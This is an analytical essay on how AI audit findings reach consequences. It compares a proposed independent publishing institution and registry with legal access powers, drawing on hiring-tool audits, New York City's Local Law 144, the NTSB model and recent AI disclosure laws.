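# Publishing AI audit findings: the case for an independent institution, with lessons from journalism, peer review and watchdogs

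## From an audit finding to a consequence

AI auditors examine AI systems they did not build, to hold someone to account for what the systems do. The practice borrows from financial auditing, security testing and field experiments in which matched pairs of testers approached the same landlord to expose discrimination. Over the past decade auditors have reported serious faults in software that scores criminal defendants, recognises faces and screens job applicants. Such a report has little effect until somebody checks it, publishes it and brings it to people with power over the system or its maker. People disagree about whether AI needs dedicated institutions for that work or needs something else first.

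### Evaluations, audits and auditors

An evaluation is a measurement of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, regardless of who makes it or why. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) with those of closed models, without assessing anyone's conduct. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

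*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for an audit. The assessors must work separately from the engineers who built the system, although they may be employees of the same company. They must examine a specific, named target, such as a product or a dataset, and not a model they trained themselves to illustrate a point. And they must compare the target with stated expectations so that someone can judge it. A mathematical paper about fairness in general is therefore not an audit, even if auditors find it useful. An audit's findings are its specific claims about a system or company.

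Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the organisation it examines, even if it is a separate firm, and external if it has none. The consultancy ORCAA was an internal auditor when the hiring-software company HireVue commissioned it to examine the company's assessments. The newsroom ProPublica was an external auditor in 2016, when it showed that a commercial risk score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

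Many writers speak instead of first-, second- and third-party audits, but definitions of "third-party" vary. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) reserves the term for auditors with no contractual tie to the target. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) records a convention under which a third-party auditor may be someone hired specifically to do the audit. The difference mattered when the screening company pymetrics paid outside researchers to audit its software. Several pymetrics employees co-wrote the resulting paper. The company marketed the work as a third-party audit, although it was plainly internal by the definition in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, and other researchers objected in an open letter.

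Internal auditors see code and data that outsiders do not, but the client often decides what they can disclose. External auditors choose their own subjects and publish freely, but they struggle to get access, and companies can ignore them or retaliate.

Birhane and colleagues divide the work itself into four stages:

- Harms discovery: the auditors decide which system to examine and what kind of harm to look for, often after complaints from people affected.
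- Standards identification: they state what the system ought to do. In American hiring this is often the four-fifths rule, a federal guideline of 1978. It treats a tool as suspect if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most-selected group.
- Performance analysis: they measure the system against that standard.
- Communication and advocacy: they bring the results to people who can use them, and may press for a change.

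Software and guidance for auditors cluster in the middle of this list. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 audit tools, including 184 for setting standards, 116 for analysing performance, 13 for advocacy and two for communicating results. The count probably understates work that people do by phone or through a lawyer, but the auditors they interviewed also described tools for this last stage as mostly an aspiration.

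### What accountability requires

The standard account of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it by how two parties, an actor and a forum, stand towards each other. The actor is under an obligation to account for what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and consequences for the actor may follow. The plainest example is a minister before parliament, but a court, an inspectorate, a professional body or even a journalist can also be a forum. Both the obligation and the consequences may be informal, so a ruined reputation counts as well as a fine, but Bovens insists that consequences must be possible. He does not accept transparency as a substitute for accountability, because no particular body has to scrutinise information that an organisation releases to everyone.

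In this scheme, an audit supplies information that a forum can use to question the actor. The audit is not itself a forum, because the auditors usually cannot require the actor to explain itself. A company, for example, is free to ignore a letter from a university team.

Some bodies both audit and impose consequences. Bovens counts public audit offices among the forums that hold others to account. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which audits how organisations handle personal data, fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. But Bovens notes that audit offices and ombudsmen usually cannot enforce their recommendations and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

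*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the scheme to AI and comes close to treating publication as the penalty. Its model case is the pymetrics audit, in which the auditors asked the company for information, judged what they received, and agreed to give it 30 days to fix problems before publishing any negative finding. Kun treats the announcement of results as the sanction. Bovens's definition allows this, because bad publicity is a consequence, but how serious a consequence it is depends on who hears of it. The employers who choose screening software may not mind a negative finding, and job applicants have no say in the choice.

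### One finding, five steps

The path from a finding to a consequence has five steps. Verification is a check by someone other than the author. Publication puts the finding on the public record. Dissemination gets it to people who can act on it, in a form they can use. Follow-up means going back to the company to see what it has done. Action is what a party with power then does, such as an employer canceling a contract, a regulator opening a case, or a vendor repairing its product. The order can vary, and a finding can be lost at any step.

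In a hypothetical case, a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, one in sales and one in accounts. A university team collects records, with consent, from 2,400 applicants who all meet the advertised requirements.

| | Majority applicants recommended | Minority applicants recommended | Minority rate ÷ majority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
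| Accounts | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 1.10 |
| Both jobs pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 195 of 400 (48.75%) | 0.975 |

The team found that the tool rejects qualified minority applicants for the sales job at a rate that fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin.

The first hazard is that verification can wrongly dismiss a finding. A reviewer who pools the two jobs gets a ratio of 0.975 and reports that nothing is wrong. In a similar real case, researchers pooled data from one hiring vendor and saw very little adverse impact. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, later analysed each position separately, using 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by that vendor's algorithms. They found that about 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants, and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants, went to positions where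 the algorithm had an adverse impact on the applicant's group.

*AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, by the journalist Ryan General (2026), identifies the platform as pymetrics, which now belongs to Harver. Pymetrics had passed its earlier audit, and Kun held it up as an example of accountability done well. The earlier auditors did not necessarily make a mistake. They had examined the company's code and safeguards, including whether it ran its four-fifths test correctly, and passing those checks does not show how real applicants fare in each job.

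Checking can also rightly discredit a finding. In the invented case, the sales figure is based on 100 minority applicants, and people the tool rejected may have been more willing to share their records than people it recommended. Only someone with the vendor's full data could determine whether the figure is right. Bommasani and colleagues say they are the only group to have independently studied deployed hiring algorithms at scale, so a second opinion would be hard to find.

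Suppose the finding survives, but the vendor's lawyers write to the university alleging that the team broke the tool's terms of service, and the university decides to wait. External auditors have reason to fear this. In 2021, as Ojewale and colleagues recount, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were using volunteers' data to study its advertising. The company suggested that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, required this, but backed away from the claim when the agency called it inaccurate. An internal auditor's obstacle is more likely to be the contract. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, HireVue placed ORCAA's final report behind a non-disclosure agreement and drew criticism for misrepresenting its contents.

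A published finding can still miss its audience. The invented paper appears in a conference volume that personnel managers do not read, and the rejected applicants do not know which tool screened them. Employers also have no obvious place to look, because Ojewale and colleagues found no registry of audit reports. The Stanford-led study of 2026 got wider coverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* presented it under the university's name. Dunham (2026) covered it for a trade magazine for personnel managers, in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, and General wrote about it for NextShark, a news site with a largely Asian American readership. But retelling a finding can introduce errors. If a summary of the invented finding drops the words "for the sales job", the vendor can truthfully answer that its tool recommends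 both groups at nearly the same rate.

The next step is follow-up. The vendor announces a new version and says it solves the problem. The audit team's records cover only the old version, its grant has ended, and nobody tests the new one. In the survey of practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, more than 65 per cent of respondents reported an unmet need for the audited party to commit to fixing problems within a set time.

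Finally, a forum must know whom to question before it can act. In the invented case, the employer says the vendor is responsible because it built the tool, and the vendor replies that employers make the hiring decisions. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a similar problem inside a single organisation. A poorly trained personnel officer relies on applicant-rating software because management expects it and time is short. Blaming that officer alone would miss most of those responsible.

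Forums can also be slow. Kun recounts how teachers in Houston won in court against a secret algorithm that rated their work, about a decade after the school district introduced it. HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis in its assessments, only after a campaign group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

Courts and regulators are now examining hiring software. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reported a California lawsuit in which an applicant alleges that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) followed a month later. The timing is consistent with an audit finding leading to consequences, but timing alone cannot show that the Stanford-led study influenced anyone.

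### Who does the work now, and what people disagree about

Several kinds of organisation share these jobs today. AI developers test their own models and publish the results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. Non-profit evaluators such as METR test models on terms they agree with the companies. Government institutes, including the AI Security Institute, run and publish evaluations, and university groups produce studies that other academics review. Newsrooms such as ProPublica and The Markup do their own investigating, checking and publishing. Campaign groups combine testing with advocacy. In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that two recruitment platforms had given identical CVs different scores on different attempts. Companies, regulators, courts and legislatures are the ones who can act on findings. No kind of organisation is clearly responsible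 for follow-up, and Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits achieve the accountability they aim for.

One proposed remedy is a publishing institution, meaning a lasting organisation independent of the companies it reports on. It would check findings, publish and publicise them, and follow up later. Advocates of legal powers reply that a company can ignore published findings if it has no duty to open its records or answer questions, so they want legislation first. Advocates of confidential reporting want auditors to tell the developer or a regulator privately, because publicity may show attackers a method and make companies less willing to let auditors in. Others see no need for a new body because existing newspapers, journals and watchdogs could take on AI findings with more money and expertise.

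These views differ on four questions. The first is whether publicity changes what companies do, including companies that nobody has yet exposed. If it seldom does, the case for legal powers is stronger. The second is who has the skill and the data to check a technical finding. A new institution would need both as much as any newspaper would. The third is who controls the release of findings, since an evaluator that depends on a developer for access may have to give that developer a say over the text. The fourth is who pays, because the parties with the most money and the most interest in the result are often the companies being examined.

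## The case for an independent institution that publishes findings

The case for a publishing institution draws on researchers who study AI audits, journalists, and people who have served on oversight bodies, though no single author has set out the whole of it. It starts from the premise that auditors can already find faults, but nobody has the job of publishing their findings. The audited company would rather not publicise them, and governments act late or for reasons of their own, so the job should go to an institution independent of both.

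### A layer between companies and states

Julie Owono makes the broadest version of the argument in a 2026 Just Security essay, *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. "What is missing," she writes, "is an independent public interest layer of accountability." Owono is a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what its users may post. The board's *Board Member Spotlight* identifies her as executive director of the digital rights group Internet Sans Frontières.

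She argues that companies drop their own rules when the rules become inconvenient. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy and, by her account, all but removed a pledge not to train or deploy models before adequate safeguards existed. The company's chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI has a safety committee, but the committee does not publish its decisions. She also criticises governments for overreaching. Gabon suspended Facebook and TikTok, citing false information and cyberbullying. The US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company resisted some military uses of its models, and some commentators saw the label as retaliation.

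Owono proposes an institutional layer, rather than one new body, between the people who produce findings and the people who can act on them. It would include oversight boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users. She recommends that an oversight body report whether the company did what it was asked to do, in plain language and in several languages, and put those reports before investors. Meta's board already does some of this. The board cannot make Meta follow its general recommendations, but one of its committees tracks the company's response and publishes an assessment.

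Meta, which funds the Oversight Board, agreed in advance to obey its rulings on individual posts. A publisher of audit findings would have no such agreement with a company that never invited scrutiny. Owono gives good reasons for wanting a third party, but the failures of companies and governments are not evidence that a third party without powers would do better.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* connects the idea to democratic theory by arguing that people need ways to contest decisions that go against the public interest, beyond voting and organised deliberation. This requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and access to alternative and independent information. A publishing institution would supply that information. For example, a job applicant who knows only what the vendor says about a hiring tool has no basis for challenging it.

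Such information is still scarce. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that independent evaluation still depends on the cooperation of a few leading developers. Outside evaluators usually get access because a developer invites or pays them. The developers largely decide what the evaluators test, what becomes public and how to interpret it. A company can then use an audit as advertising, which Kun and others call audit-washing. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Raji and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had obtained its photographs of faces.

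### What happened after past audits

The main evidence for this view is a survey by Birhane and colleagues, who compared what different kinds of auditor had achieved. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 by reading the proceedings of selected computing conferences and searching two large digital libraries. They left out general science journals and most work in economics and sociology. Outside academia, they chose examples from five domains.

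| Domain | What Birhane and colleagues examined | Effects they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 341 studies | Often unclear; media coverage; occasional reforms to systems |
| Journalism | ProPublica and The Markup | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms to systems, further research |
| Civil society | Six organisations, including the ACLU | Court victories, media coverage, moratoriums, abolition of systems |
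| Government | One British and one American agency | Fines and new standards |
| Consultancies and corporate audits | ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, plus some corporate reports | Corporate reports: reforms and promises of more; consultancies: mostly unclear |
| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO and Luminos.Law | Foxglove: withdrawal of systems, disclosure of secret contracts; the others: unclear |

Birhane and colleagues defined impact as any change to the audited system, the audited organisation or the institutions around it that followed directly from the audit. They looked for evidence in the audit reports and in news stories, and they were deliberately generous, counting media coverage of a neglected harm as impact.

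On this basis they concluded that "journalistic audits result in the most impactful outcomes". ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a criminal risk score had become a model for the field. Work by ProPublica and The Markup had prompted large technology companies to make changes and regulators to act. For example, the US Justice Department required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. An algorithm for allocating donated livers, which favoured rich patients in cities, was scrapped. Campaign groups often had significant effects too, frequently through the courts. In Idaho the ACLU won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to benefits for people with developmental disabilities. The three consultancies had little visible effect, apart from ORCAA's indirect influence on a White House policy document.

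Birhane and colleagues also suggest why academic audits tended to achieve less. Among academic audits of products and models, 32.5 per cent of abstracts mentioned some form of the word "bias" but only 14 per cent mentioned "accountability", and few papers demanded a specific change. The academic audits with the most visible effects tended to name a company and attract the attention of news outlets, activists and regulators. Birhane and colleagues judged that an audit's aims and choice of target mattered more than the details of how auditors carried it out. Birhane said in Perugia in April 2026, during an international journalism festival, that audit work is "not going to be impactful if we don't work with journalists", as reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Lessons From Perugia* (2026).

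However, the comparison between journalism and academia is lopsided. The academic sample includes every suitable paper the searches turned up, even minor ones. For journalism, the researchers picked two outlets because they were prominent and had done a lot of auditing. A fairer test would compare ordinary newsroom stories about algorithms with ordinary papers, or the best of each. The best-known academic audit, the 2018 Gender Shades study of commercial face classifiers, also led to improvements in the systems it examined.

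Newsrooms also choose their targets differently. ProPublica and The Markup looked mainly at large companies and public programmes, often after tips from the public, and an editor has good reason to prefer a story with identifiable victims and a well-known culprit. Such cases may be more likely to end in reform whoever publishes them, so an institution that took on duller findings, such as those about a mid-sized vendor's scoring tool, should not expect the same success. But the preference for newsworthy targets also leaves a gap that the institution could fill. GIJN's *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable*, which came out of a 2025 meeting of about 100 investigative journalists, editors and researchers, says that hype and novelty often drive AI reporting at the expense of questions about power and impact.

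Birhane and colleagues also did not measure impact on a common scale. They counted both a settlement with the Justice Department and a burst of media coverage as impact, with no rule for weighing one against the other. Newsrooms keep records of what their stories achieve, whereas the effects of an academic paper may take years to show. Consultancies keep much of their work confidential, so "unclear" means only that outsiders could not see an effect, and a client may have fixed its system without saying so publicly.

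*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger set of cases more uniformly. It used a language model to record who did what after each of 1,060 incidents from AIAAC, a public repository of controversies over AI and automation. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 of the incidents, the media 77 and AI companies 72. The party responsible faced a penalty in 114 incidents, and government bodies helped impose it in 101 of them. The study concluded that journalistic investigations "rarely lead to accountability on their own". For instance, New York's Rikers Island jail kept using an analytics system from the consultancy McKinsey after a ProPublica exposé.

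This is less damaging to the case for a publishing institution than it looks. A newspaper cannot fine anyone, so a count of penalties was bound to favour governments. The totals also don't show how many official investigations began with a news story. In South Korea, the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in schools, and a government investigation and a new law followed. The repository also draws mainly on public sources such as news articles, so most of its incidents had already received some publicity. In a check against human coders, the language model identified the actors correctly only 79 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate could easily make the small difference between the media and companies unreliable, but probably not the large gap between governments and everyone else. Most plausibly, publishers can start a process that bodies with legal powers usually have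 to finish.

### A registry of audit results

Raji and colleagues approached the problem by looking at other industries. They compared 13 audit schemes, covering subjects from organic food to nursing homes and company accounts, and drew up a list of what AI lacked:

- A national incident reporting system would let the public complain about algorithms and so point auditors towards likely targets. Its managers would have to correct for the fact that people in poor neighbourhoods tend to complain less.
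- An audit oversight board would set standards, watch over auditors and discipline those who broke the rules. The model is the American board that has supervised the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal.
- Accredited auditors would get controlled access to systems and data. Journalists, law firms and campaign groups could qualify, as well as academics.
- Auditors would go back and repeat their assessments after a product's release.
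- A registry would hold the results of all audits.

The registry comes closest to what a publishing institution would do. Every audit would end in a report, and a database would make at least a summary available, either to everyone or to people who passed vetting.

The registry would limit the control that companies have over the audits they commission. A company can insist on reviewing the report before publication and press for changes. It can also make readers sign a non-disclosure agreement, as HireVue did. If every result had to go into the registry, the company could no longer decide whether the public or a regulator learned of it, and anyone could compare the company's own account with the registered summary. Buyers could compare products, regulators could learn of a problem without waiting for a complaint, and standards bodies could see which failures recur.

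Publishing findings would also let outsiders check the auditors. Raji and colleagues cite research on inspections by the accounting firm PwC that missed several major violations. Other researchers and campaign groups could not verify the audits because they were confidential.

The proposal would withhold some findings to protect trade secrets. Raji and colleagues point to two American precedents. The board that supervises company auditors does not publish the faults it finds in an audit firm's work if the firm fixes them within 12 months. The Food and Drug Administration releases a summary of the evidence on a medical device and removes confidential material from the rest. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a more detailed scheme. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, a business using the product would receive the parts relevant to it, and standards bodies would get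 anonymous totals. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. A rejected applicant might learn from this summary that a hiring tool had passed overall, but not that it had done badly for one sales job, because that result stayed in the confidential version.

A registry would also work only if filing were mandatory. If it were voluntary, companies would let their auditors register good results and use contracts to keep bad ones confidential, and the registry would make the industry look better than it is. Raji and colleagues deliberately leave open whether legislation, regulation or self-regulation should bring in their reforms. Even a legal duty may not be enough. New York City has required employers to publish summaries of bias audits of their hiring tools since 2023, but early research found that few had done so and that their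 methods varied widely, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). California passed a law in September 2026 that sets up a registry of AI auditors, but the registry won't include their findings.

Even a complete registry would only store reports. Somebody would still have to check them, explain them and bring them to the people who could use them.

### Where findings get lost

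A calculation with invented numbers shows why advocates concentrate on publication. Suppose auditors produce 100 findings in a year. Other people verify 60 per cent of them, and half of the verified findings are published. Of the published findings, 30 per cent reach someone able to act, and 40 per cent of those lead to action. The first row of the table uses these numbers, and the other rows change some of them.

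| Illustrative scenario | Findings | Verified | Published | Reach someone able to act | Lead to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60 | 30 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Twice as many audits | 200 | 120 | 60 | 18 | 7.2 |
| Publication at 90%, reach at 60% | 100 | 60 | 54 | 32.4 | 13.0 |
| The same, but action at 5% | 100 | 60 | 54 | 32.4 | 1.6 |

Doubling the number of audits doubles the consequences, while improving publication and dissemination multiplies them by 3.6 with no extra audits. The second gain is large because the starting rates for those two steps were low.

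The last row supports the case for establishing legal powers first. If companies and regulators act on only 5 per cent of the findings that reach them, the improved system produces fewer than half the consequences of the original one. Even if publication and dissemination were perfect and all 60 verified findings reached someone able to act, only three would lead to action, still fewer than under the original system.

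The figure of 3.6 is simple arithmetic, because each percentage applies to the findings left after the previous step. The comparisons also assume that changing one rate doesn't affect the others, which may well be false. Auditors probably publish their most striking findings already, so the extra 24 in the third row would be weaker. If those 24 led to action half as often as the rest, the total would be about 10 instead of 13. A regulator with a fixed staff might also act on a smaller share of findings if it received more of them. But a publisher with a reputation for accuracy might persuade regulators to act more often.

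The calculation also counts a large fine and a minor software fix as one consequence each. It leaves out faults that a company repairs after a private warning, as well as general deterrence, the effect on companies that fear the same exposure. It also omits the cost of the work and the harm a false finding can do to the company it names.

Real data give only a rough idea of the action rate. In the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied, 15 per cent led to a remedy, such as a penalty or compensation, and 28 per cent to a reform, such as a redesign or a new policy. Some incidents may have led to both, so the share with at least one lies between 28 and 43 per cent. A rate of 40 per cent is therefore possible if any response counts as action. But only 11 per cent of incidents led to penalties and 6 per cent to compensation. Because the repository probably over-represents high-profile cases,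 ordinary audit findings may well lead to action less often.

### Why an organisation and not an author

A researcher can already post a finding online in an afternoon. The argument for an institution is that it can help with what follows over the next months and years, which may begin with a letter from the company's lawyers.

In the United States, auditors who collect data from a website against its terms of service worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law with no clear exemption for public-interest research. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that it was insane "how much lawyering I need to even get one tool off the ground". Raji and colleagues record that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action and that Clearview AI subpoenaed watchdog groups. Working inside a company is not necessarily safer. Google dismissed researchers on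 its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. An organisation can keep lawyers on hand, spread the cost over many projects, and stand by a finding after its author has left. But it has more to lose in a lawsuit than a doctoral student, so its lawyers may make it cautious.

Reputation also takes time to build. Most people cannot check a technical finding and have to judge it by its source. A single author may publish only one audit in a career, which gives readers little evidence to judge by. An organisation that publishes dozens, and corrects its mistakes openly, builds a record readers can examine. Birhane and colleagues note that companies can easily ignore external auditors whose legitimacy is in doubt. A new institution would face the same doubts at first, however, and one serious error could make readers distrust everything else it had published.

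AI products also change quickly, which makes archives important. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and setting that the evaluators tested. A useful record must therefore state which version the auditors tested, when they tested it and what they left out. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether a vendor's new release fixed the old fault, and a lawyer bringing a case years afterwards may be unable to show how the system worked at the time.

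Repeated audits can check whether a company has kept its promises, which a single study cannot do. Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, and repeated audits revealed that it had not. Such audits also need infrastructure that someone maintains. The Markup persuaded hundreds of people to share their social media feeds with its reporters, and some journalists now want to build similar panels around the world. An auditor in the study by Ojewale and colleagues described the constant work of keeping data-collection software working as websites change.

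Retaining lawyers, building a track record, keeping archives and running long projects all require a lasting organisation, but it need not be a new one. In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, Venturini and Meira (2026) call for a permanent international mechanism to document the harms of AI, but think that strengthening this work "does not necessarily require creating new institutions". They would give steady funding and shared standards to the campaign groups, journalists, unions and independent researchers who already collect the evidence, and create formal channels for bringing it to the United Nations.

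## The case for putting legal powers first

Advocates of legal powers agree that findings get lost, but they blame the law more than the lack of a publisher. Before anyone builds a new institution, they want legislatures to create a right of access to systems and records, a duty to disclose certain facts, and sanctions for companies that refuse. They argue that without these, publication changes little unless customers, investors or others already have leverage over the company.

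New York City's Local Law 144 is a partial test of putting legal powers first. Since July 2023 it has required employers to publish audits of their hiring tools, but it gives outsiders no access to the tools and its penalties are modest.

### New York City's hiring law

An employer covered by Local Law 144 must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses an automated tool. For each sex and racial group, the auditor works out the share of applicants the tool selects, or scores above the median, and divides it by the share for the most-favoured group to get an impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, not even the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law's drafters expected job seekers to avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers towards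 fairer tools.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audit results in the autumn of 2023. The students searched as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking their findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 14 of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city had posted an audit. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for shops or warehouses.

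Other researchers also found few audits. In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves (2024) could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had published one. The institute and its American partner, Data & Society, had also interviewed more than a dozen auditors and other experts, and Groves concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98 per cent used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

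These low counts do not prove that most employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Of two employers using the same software, only one might need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said it did not. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for situations where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers itself exempt, or is hiding an audit.

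Some employers were probably hiding audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

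The law gives employers a reason to withhold bad audit results. Anyone who wants to sue for discrimination can use a published result as evidence, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the fines for not publishing. Those fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A cautious lawyer might well advise an employer not to publish.

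Even the published ratios can mislead, because many applicants do not state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the impact ratio with a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, which passes. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected ten of them. If all 50 were women, the tool would have selected 50 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that such missing data could often put the audited tools in violation of the rule.

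### Discretion, enforcement or readers

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

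The department relied on complaints but received only two in two years by the Comptroller's count, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from a company that sells IT services. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75 per cent of the test calls. Even a working helpline would not have helped much, because few applicants could tell they had grounds to complain.

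The audits were meant for job seekers but were hard to find and use. The trained students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages of an employer's site. None of the reports they did find explained the numbers well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The city kept no central collection, and some employers posted each new audit at the old web address, erasing the previous year's. A publishing institution could have fixed much of this. Gerchick and colleagues did some of the work themselves, with a public tracker and permanent copies of the reports.

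So people did read the audits, and more thoroughly than the department did, but they could not find out whether the other employers had anything to publish. According to Wright and colleagues, neither could the department, because the law gave it no power to check. That makes the employers' discretion the most damaging of the three faults. A better publisher would have told applicants more about the few employers that had released audits, and a more diligent department would have corrected those employers' paperwork, but neither could have done much about the rest.

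Local Law 144 is awkward evidence for the legal-powers view because it is itself a law. Employers and software vendors lobbied while the city was drafting the rules, and Groves records that the duty to commission audits moved from vendors, who hold the data and the code, to employers, who usually have neither. Groves concludes that the next such law should let regulators inspect companies and demand documents, with penalties too large to treat as a business cost. Sceptics can reply that the same lobbyists will try to influence that law too. Local Law 144 did some good by giving auditors a standard test, and auditors said it had led some companies to adopt wider safeguards.

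### An investigator with compulsory access

American aviation has long combined legal access with publication. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates civil aviation accidents. Its staff can enter the site, take the wreckage, inspect records and issue subpoenas that a court will enforce. The airline and the manufacturer usually join the fact-finding because they know the aircraft best, but their lawyers and insurers are not allowed to. The board alone decides on the probable cause, then publishes the evidence, a report and recommendations.

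Boeing took part in the investigation of a January 2024 accident without gaining any editorial control. A panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and within about a month the National Transportation Safety Board published a preliminary report that four bolts were missing. In March the board's chair complained to the Senate that Boeing had not named the workers who had handled the panel, and Boeing soon supplied the names. In June, after a Boeing executive discussed the investigation with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to the information investigators were gathering.

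The National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine anyone or order a repair. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must answer in writing within 90 days, and the answer is public. The Federal Aviation Administration, part of that department, can then ground an aircraft or change the rules. The law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. New York offered employers no such protection when it asked them to publish evidence that could be used against them.

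This model supports only part of the case for putting legal powers first. The board needs legal powers to get its evidence, but its influence comes from careful public reports and from a regulator that can act on them. A publisher of AI findings might likewise need a right of access more than a power to punish.

An AI investigator would also need a trigger for its investigations. A plane crash is obvious, and pilots can report lesser incidents through a separate confidential scheme. A hiring tool that rejects too many qualified applicants causes no visible accident, so an investigator that waited for one would never examine the tool. The effect of AI laws that require companies to report incidents therefore depends heavily on how those laws define an incident.

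### What AI developers must disclose

By October 2026 three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists the states as California, New York and Illinois, and describes laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI products and models, and a code of practice sets out how developers of the most powerful models can comply with it. The EU's Digital Services Act covers all online intermediary services offered there. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties under that act, such as yearly audits and data access for researchers.

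| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers' safety frameworks; a report with each new frontier model | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery; summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | Large developers' safety protocols | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | None required |
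| EU AI Act, code of practice | Summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; no right for researchers |
| EU Digital Services Act (extra duties of the largest platforms and search engines) | Yearly independent audits, minus confidential material | Unedited audit reports | Vetted researchers can apply for platform data |

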